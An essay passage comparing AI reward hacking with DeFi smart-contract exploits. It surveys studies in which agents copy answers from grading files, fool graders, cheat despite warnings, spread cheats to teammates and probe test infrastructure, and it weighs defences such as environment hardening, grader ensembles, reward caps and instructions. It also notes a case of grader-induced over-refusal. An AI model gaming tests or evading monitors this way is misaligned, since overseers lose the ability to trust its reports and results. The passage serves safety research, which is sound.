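One anecdote in Dharna and colleagues' collection involves both failures they distinguish, a flawed reward and a loosely constrained environment. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, which earned more reward than winning the battle. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues explain that the two failures are hard to separate because the reward and the environment together define the task. The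 same problem made it hard to decide whether Bonzo Lend's oracle was part of the lender.

### Measurements the agent can influence

These exploits most closely resemble reward hacking in that the agent can manipulate the measurement itself. In one robotics experiment, people used a single camera view to judge whether a claw was holding an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the claw was holding the object. Similarly, a lender that takes its price from one small pool relies on a single measurement, which a borrower can distort by trading in that pool.

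*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a very small version of the problem. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. Across 20 layouts, a program that always hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and removed none of it, while one that tried to remove the dirt scored 23.9 and removed an average of 3.6 of the four pieces. An agent trained only on the sensor's score scored 23 and never put any dirt in the bin. Osei trained agents on only one layout, but the experiment shows how a proxy can fail to distinguish success from concealment.

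Some proxies also depend on separate accounts or agents having separate interests. In a training method called PAIRED, a program creates challenges meant to be suitably difficult for a learning agent, and difficulty is measured by how much better a second agent does on the same challenge. In a robotics task, the program made the challenge easy for the second agent and hard for the learner, because the program and the second agent were both rewarded for a wider gap. The researchers never fully established how the program distinguished the two agents. The same assumption failed when Eisenberg took both sides of the bet on Mango's token and when Euler's exploiter acted as both borrower and liquidator.

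### Safe parts and stronger search

In both fields, parts that are harmless alone can also combine badly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An AI system trained on the score found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Points, reappearing targets and a lagoon are all reasonable features of a game, and Euler's donation feature and liquidation discount also had reasonable purposes. Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers have to judge a reward together with its whole environment. AI researchers at least control the simulator, whereas strangers can add contracts to a DeFi protocol's environment at any time.

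Stronger search can expose gaps that were already there. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Balancer's rounding error was similarly harmless for years, until someone worked out how to magnify it. The effect of reasoning training on specification gaming is further evidence that stronger search exposes existing gaps. The finding that models gamed more when they had more room to reason before acting is weaker evidence.

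More capable models do not always cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. Gray Swan's results support this, since some of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates. Smart contracts differ from AI systems here because better search makes flaws easier to find, but someone must also be willing to exploit them. On a public blockchain, somebody almost always is, so a contract becomes unsafe once anybody can find its flaw, whereas a capable AI system may find the same kind of flaw and not exploit it.

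Gaming also spreads by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In crypto, attackers used rounding errors against Hundred Finance years before someone used one against Balancer, and the Tectonic exploit repeated much of Mango's. The reasons for copying may differ, since human exploiters copy exploits that have made money, whereas most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

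### Where the comparison breaks down

Most exploiters are outsiders with goals of their own. Mango did not make Eisenberg want money, and changing its rules could not have changed that. A lender also has to withstand everyone who can reach it, so it is unsafe if even one in a hundred thousand users has the skill and willingness to drain it. An AI developer, by contrast, deploys a particular system and can influence how it tends to behave.

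That influence can also reinforce gaming. When an unintended shortcut earns a reward, training makes the system more likely to take it again, and the habit may carry over to other tasks. The rise in gaming outside the coding settings is some evidence of this, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether models had learned specific tricks or a general style of reasoning. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A contract that pays an exploiter may attract others, but it doesn't change the first one's character.

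This weakens the economic reasoning that explains crypto exploits so well. An exploiter who expects to lose money usually picks another target. The model that invented a summary gained nothing from it, since its training was over and it was no longer being rewarded. A habit formed in training can persist where gaming has no benefit, so expected profit is a poor guide to when an AI system will cheat.

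AI developers can revise a reward before anyone relies on the trained model. A failed training run wastes time and computing power, whereas depositors can lose their savings to a failed lending rule, often within minutes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies such revisions and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. That guarantee is narrow, and the StarCraft agents show that a system may exploit another gap once the first is fixed. Changing a reward also doesn't affect a model already trained on the old one until the developer retrains it. Still, a developer who notices the problem early has options that the owners of a permanent contract lack.

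The two records also leave out different things. A flaw enters the crypto record only if somebody found it and thought it worth using, so nobody knows how many similar flaws remain in contracts with too little money to attract attention. Bots can lower the profit that makes an attack worthwhile, as the millions of sandwich attacks for around $10 each show, but never to zero. The AI record includes many more trivial cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents reported by users, 40.7% of which did no real damage. Most concern other kinds of misbehaviour, and only 217 were labelled as reward hacking.

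Cheating by AI is also harder to notice than missing money. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. AISI couldn't rely on asking the models either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Everyone can see a drained vault within minutes, even if people spend years arguing about whether the withdrawal was allowed. Blockchain losses are therefore good evidence of how much a bad proxy can cost, but they provide little evidence of how often proxies are bad. Controlled tests are more useful for that, as long as their scenarios resemble the work AI systems do.

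## Do the defences that worked carry over to AI?

Controlled tests can also measure how well a defence works. A lender with a borrowing cap usually differs from one without in many other ways, so the cap's effect is hard to isolate. With AI, a researcher can give the same model the same task before and after changing a single rule. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such tests on rough counterparts of most contract defences, but hardly any on delays and vetoes.

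### Closing gaps in the environment

When developers find a missing check in a smart contract, they can add it. Similarly, AI developers can repair the environment a model works in, including the files it can reach and the program that grades it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested such repairs on 13 models from four companies. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records, and a model could complete all of them honestly. Thaman copied the layout of common benchmarks, which often leave grading files where the agent can read them. In one task, the answers were in an index file near the log that the agent was supposed to search, and OpenAI's o3 copied them.

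The hardened version restricted file access, protected the grading files, enforced strict output formats, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Tightening the boundary around the grading had the largest effect of any single change, cutting exploits by 41.5% on its own.

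Some of this drop follows from how Thaman counted, because reading the index file was an exploit by definition and hardening removed the file. The program that searched for exploits could also detect only certain kinds, so the true rate after hardening may be above 0.8%. But once the file was gone, the agent that had copied the answers solved the task honestly, as a designer would want.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the shortcuts, so that an honest solution took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models then cheated more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, although an increase that small in a single model could be chance. A test with an unchanged flaw can apparently become unsafe when the honest work gets longer, just as a lender with an unchanged flaw can become unsafe when its deposits grow.

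Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the repairs. They first moved grading to a separate machine that receives only the agent's finished work. One model then searched for ways to cheat, with the grading code open to it, and another repaired what it found, over and over. Each repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions and leave the task solvable for a model starting afresh. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this for 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, and the researchers then set stronger models to attack the result. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

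| What the model was doing | Original | Separate grading only | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with the grading code to read | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The two other models that attacked the repaired tasks with access to the code succeeded in 49.3% and 40.2% of attempts. Attackers can always read a smart contract's code, so the last row is the fairer comparison with smart contracts. AI developers have the advantage that they can keep their grading code private, but a model in training can still learn from its rewards what the grader accepts.

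When the researchers repaired each task only once, using a batch of attacks, and skipped the safeguards, the ordinary success rate fell from 94.4% to 83.0%. Checks in smart contracts block honest transactions in much the same way.

This contract defence carries over best. It may work better in AI than in contracts, because a developer can run many rounds of attack and repair before anything depends on the grader, while a contract's owners may have only one chance before launch.

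### Several graders, or one known answer

Just as a lender can combine several prices, AI developers can average the scores of several graders, often AI models themselves. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the condition for this to help. If J graders have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

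Averaging the scores of five graders with unrelated errors reduces the variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², and adding more graders with the same correlation can't bring it below 0.6σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the graders share, because it doesn't make their scores differ. Similarly, the prices on Mango's three exchanges agreed because Eisenberg had moved all three.

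*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested averaging on a small model trained on school mathematics, with graders' judgements of its answers as the reward. With a single grader, accuracy improved and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model filled its answers with claims that they were correct. Averaging the judgements of four graders made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Giving the grader the true answer in 1% of its checks largely prevented it.

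Majority voting also failed in another setting. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A majority vote of five strict graders rejected ten or eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the other such capitals they had known. This was over-caution rather than gaming, but it shows that a vote can leave a shared mistake almost entirely uncorrected. Among four of the graders, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

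Replacing a weak grader with a better one helps more than adding more graders like it, at least in the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). The researchers trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a grader that ticked off items on a checklist. Three stronger models that were not used in training judged the same answers. With a weak grader, the share of newly ticked medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

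Even a strong grader did not prevent losses in qualities the checklist left out. The three judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate. Certora's proofs about Balancer were similarly limited to the properties that had been specified.

Researchers can also test a grader directly. Afrin and Shihab describe stress tests by Akter and colleagues that separate a grader's response to better content from its response to features a model could exploit. This resembles estimating how much money an attacker would need to move an asset's price before making loans that rely on that price. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, caution that measures that work in controlled tests are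 harder to use in practice, because conditions change over time, false alarms cause problems and agents adapt.

The comparison with multi-source prices therefore partly holds, and both defences share a weakness. A few known answers helped more than three extra opinions, much as one heavily traded market is a better guide to price than three thinly traded ones. But known answers are easy to find in school mathematics and hard to find for medical advice. Lenders have a similar problem, because the tokens that most need a reliable outside price are the ones hardly anybody trades.

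### Limiting what one score can earn

In AI training, the counterpart of a borrowing cap is a limit on how much reward a score can bring. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several such limits on a small language model, using scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Without a limit, the score kept rising while the answers got worse, and an outside AI judge eventually preferred them to the original model's answers only 0.1% of the time, after adjusting for length. With a reward that rose quickly with the score at first and then levelled off below a fixed maximum, the figure was 70.8%.

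A different limit, which cut off scores more than one standard deviation from the mean, left the model with a win rate of zero. This is probably because the mean rose as the model learned to score higher, which raised the limit too. A lender would have the same problem if it set its borrowing cap as a share of the collateral's reported value.

Caps have a drawback in AI too. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a simple cap on reward reduced gaming but gave excellent and merely acceptable answers the same reward, which sometimes left the model worse than with no cap.

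A cap on what an exploit can earn may also fail to deter it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The agents earned extra reward for relieving artificial "needs", which provably could not exceed 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs directly. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though completing the task would have earned more in every layout checked.

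The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then go to the goal, but the agents stayed close to random behaviour and never learned the longer route. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored performance on the task in every run of one configuration, while a penalty of 0.01 hardly helped. At least for this simple learner, a large enough penalty on manipulation worked where limiting the gain from it had not.

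Osei tried to limit the gaming itself by penalising the cleaning robot that had learned to hide dirt in a room of only 25 squares. The robot lost points whenever it hid dirt or finished while still carrying some. It stopped hiding dirt and put two of the four pieces in the bin, and its sensor score stayed the same. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty didn't achieve this alone.

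In this room, an exact equation connects the three quantities:

gain in sensor score = pieces put in the bin + penalised acts.

If a hard limit allowed at most K penalised acts, the number of pieces in the bin would be at least the gain in score minus K. Osei proved this guarantee but tested only the penalty, not the limit itself. The trained robot gained 3, from two pieces in the bin and one penalised act. It hid nothing, so the penalised act must have been ending the run with a piece in its grip, although Osei writes that the robot no longer abandoned dirt.

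The equation holds because the designer had listed every way to cheat, whereas a borrowing cap needs no such list. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a constraint guarantees only the quantity it controls. A borrowing cap limits the savers' loss, while a reward cap limits the agent's reward but not the damage it does to earn it. The two caps are therefore only partly equivalent. Restricting what an agent can access is probably closer to a borrowing cap, and in Thaman's tests reduced file access alone cut exploits by 36.9%.

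### Telling the model not to cheat

Terms of use might have helped Mango in court, but they wouldn't have stopped the contract from paying Eisenberg. Instructions to an AI model can change what it does. Kouremetis gave every model the same hacking exercises with three different instructions:

| Instruction about cheating | Tasks with attempted cheating | Successes that involved cheating | Tasks solved honestly |
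|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 26.1% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 18.6% | 30 | 36.0% |
| List of forbidden acts, with a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 | 34.4% |

The middle row leaves out one model whose run failed. The warnings did not reduce honest performance and may have improved it, perhaps because models that would have looked up a solution had to work on the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without a warning and on none with the sternest warning. Kouremetis also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with no honest solution, where stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

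Some of the improvement came from making the rule clear. Without the instruction, a model that searched the web for a published solution defeated the purpose of the exercise but broke no stated rule.

Eight models still succeeded by cheating after the sternest warning, and in seven cases a model referred to the rule and then broke it. Kouremetis ran each combination only once, so differences of up to four tasks for any one model could be chance, but the overall decline is too large to be chance. Instructions to a model are partly comparable to a contract's terms of use, but they are a stronger defence because they act on the model before it does anything, while terms of use depend on a court and an exploiter somebody can identify. Instructions still work only as reliably as developers have trained the model to follow them.

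### Delay and human review

The direct AI equivalent of a timelock would hold an agent's action for a set period while someone decides whether to stop it. No published experiment seems to have compared agents with and without such a delay and counted the harmful actions reviewers caught and the legitimate ones they held up. We therefore don't know whether this defence carries over.

The closest evidence is about how hard review is. Kouremetis's team had to audit about 168,000 messages. An AI judge read the transcripts first, but it tended to miss cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The team therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns and a person who settled the remaining disagreements. They did all this after the runs had ended. A reviewer with a deadline might do no better than Beanstalk's founders did in a day.

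Pausing a training run is easier to study. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, pursuing a proxy harder either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to one point and hurts after it. Stopping at that point avoids the damage, but the proxy's score may not show where it is. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak grader, results on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The grader's score was still at or near its highest when training ended.

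Fu and colleagues found that a levelling-off in the reward could be used as a signal to stop training, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that answers may start to get worse before the proxy levels off. Both can be right, because Fu and colleagues capped the reward, which kept the answers good for longer and made the exact stopping point less important. With an uncapped reward, a developer needs some evidence of quality that isn't used in training. Similarly, Venus could pause during the Luna crash only because its team compared the frozen price feed with the market price.

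Pausing is also much less disruptive for an AI developer than for a lender. Suspending a training run doesn't lock up anyone's savings. The rollback of Cronos undid other people's transactions, but an AI developer can go back to an earlier version of a model without doing so.

### Does repair teach subtler cheating?

Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtler exploits. A low rate of detected cheating could then mean that the cheating has become harder to detect. This concern is most convincing when developers penalise a model for the cheating they detect, because the model then gets more reward from cheating they miss. In a small preliminary experiment, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that such penalties sometimes also weakened monitors that were not used in training, though a strong monitor mostly remained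 effective.

Weaker signs of the same thing appear outside training. Under Kouremetis's sternest warning, web searches for solutions fell sharply, but seven models that had never probed the test's infrastructure began to do so. The numbers are small (20 tasks, up from 15 without a warning), and the models were choosing another method rather than learning a new one.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They sorted 53,447 wrongly ticked items by the kind of mistake the grader had made, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement. The mix hardly changed during training and was similar for weak and strong graders. The models produced more of the same exploits rather than subtler ones. This is only moderately reassuring, because the study would not have counted an answer as an exploit if it fooled any of the three outside judges, and nobody repaired the grader partway through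 training.

Zeng and colleagues repaired their graders repeatedly, and attacks became less successful at every stage they measured, even when the attacking models were stronger than the one making the repairs. This shows that repair makes cheating harder, but because they didn't train the attacking models on the repaired tasks, it doesn't show what a model would learn from such training. The case of the StarCraft agents that broke the simulator after researchers fixed their reward comes closer to testing that directly, but it is a single anecdote.

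To test the objection properly, researchers would train a model, fix the gaps it had found, train it again and have people look for cheating that the new grader missed. On present evidence, the objection is a good reason for developers to keep some checks out of training and confirm afterwards that they still work, but not a good reason to leave a known gap open, since a model can learn to use that gap too.
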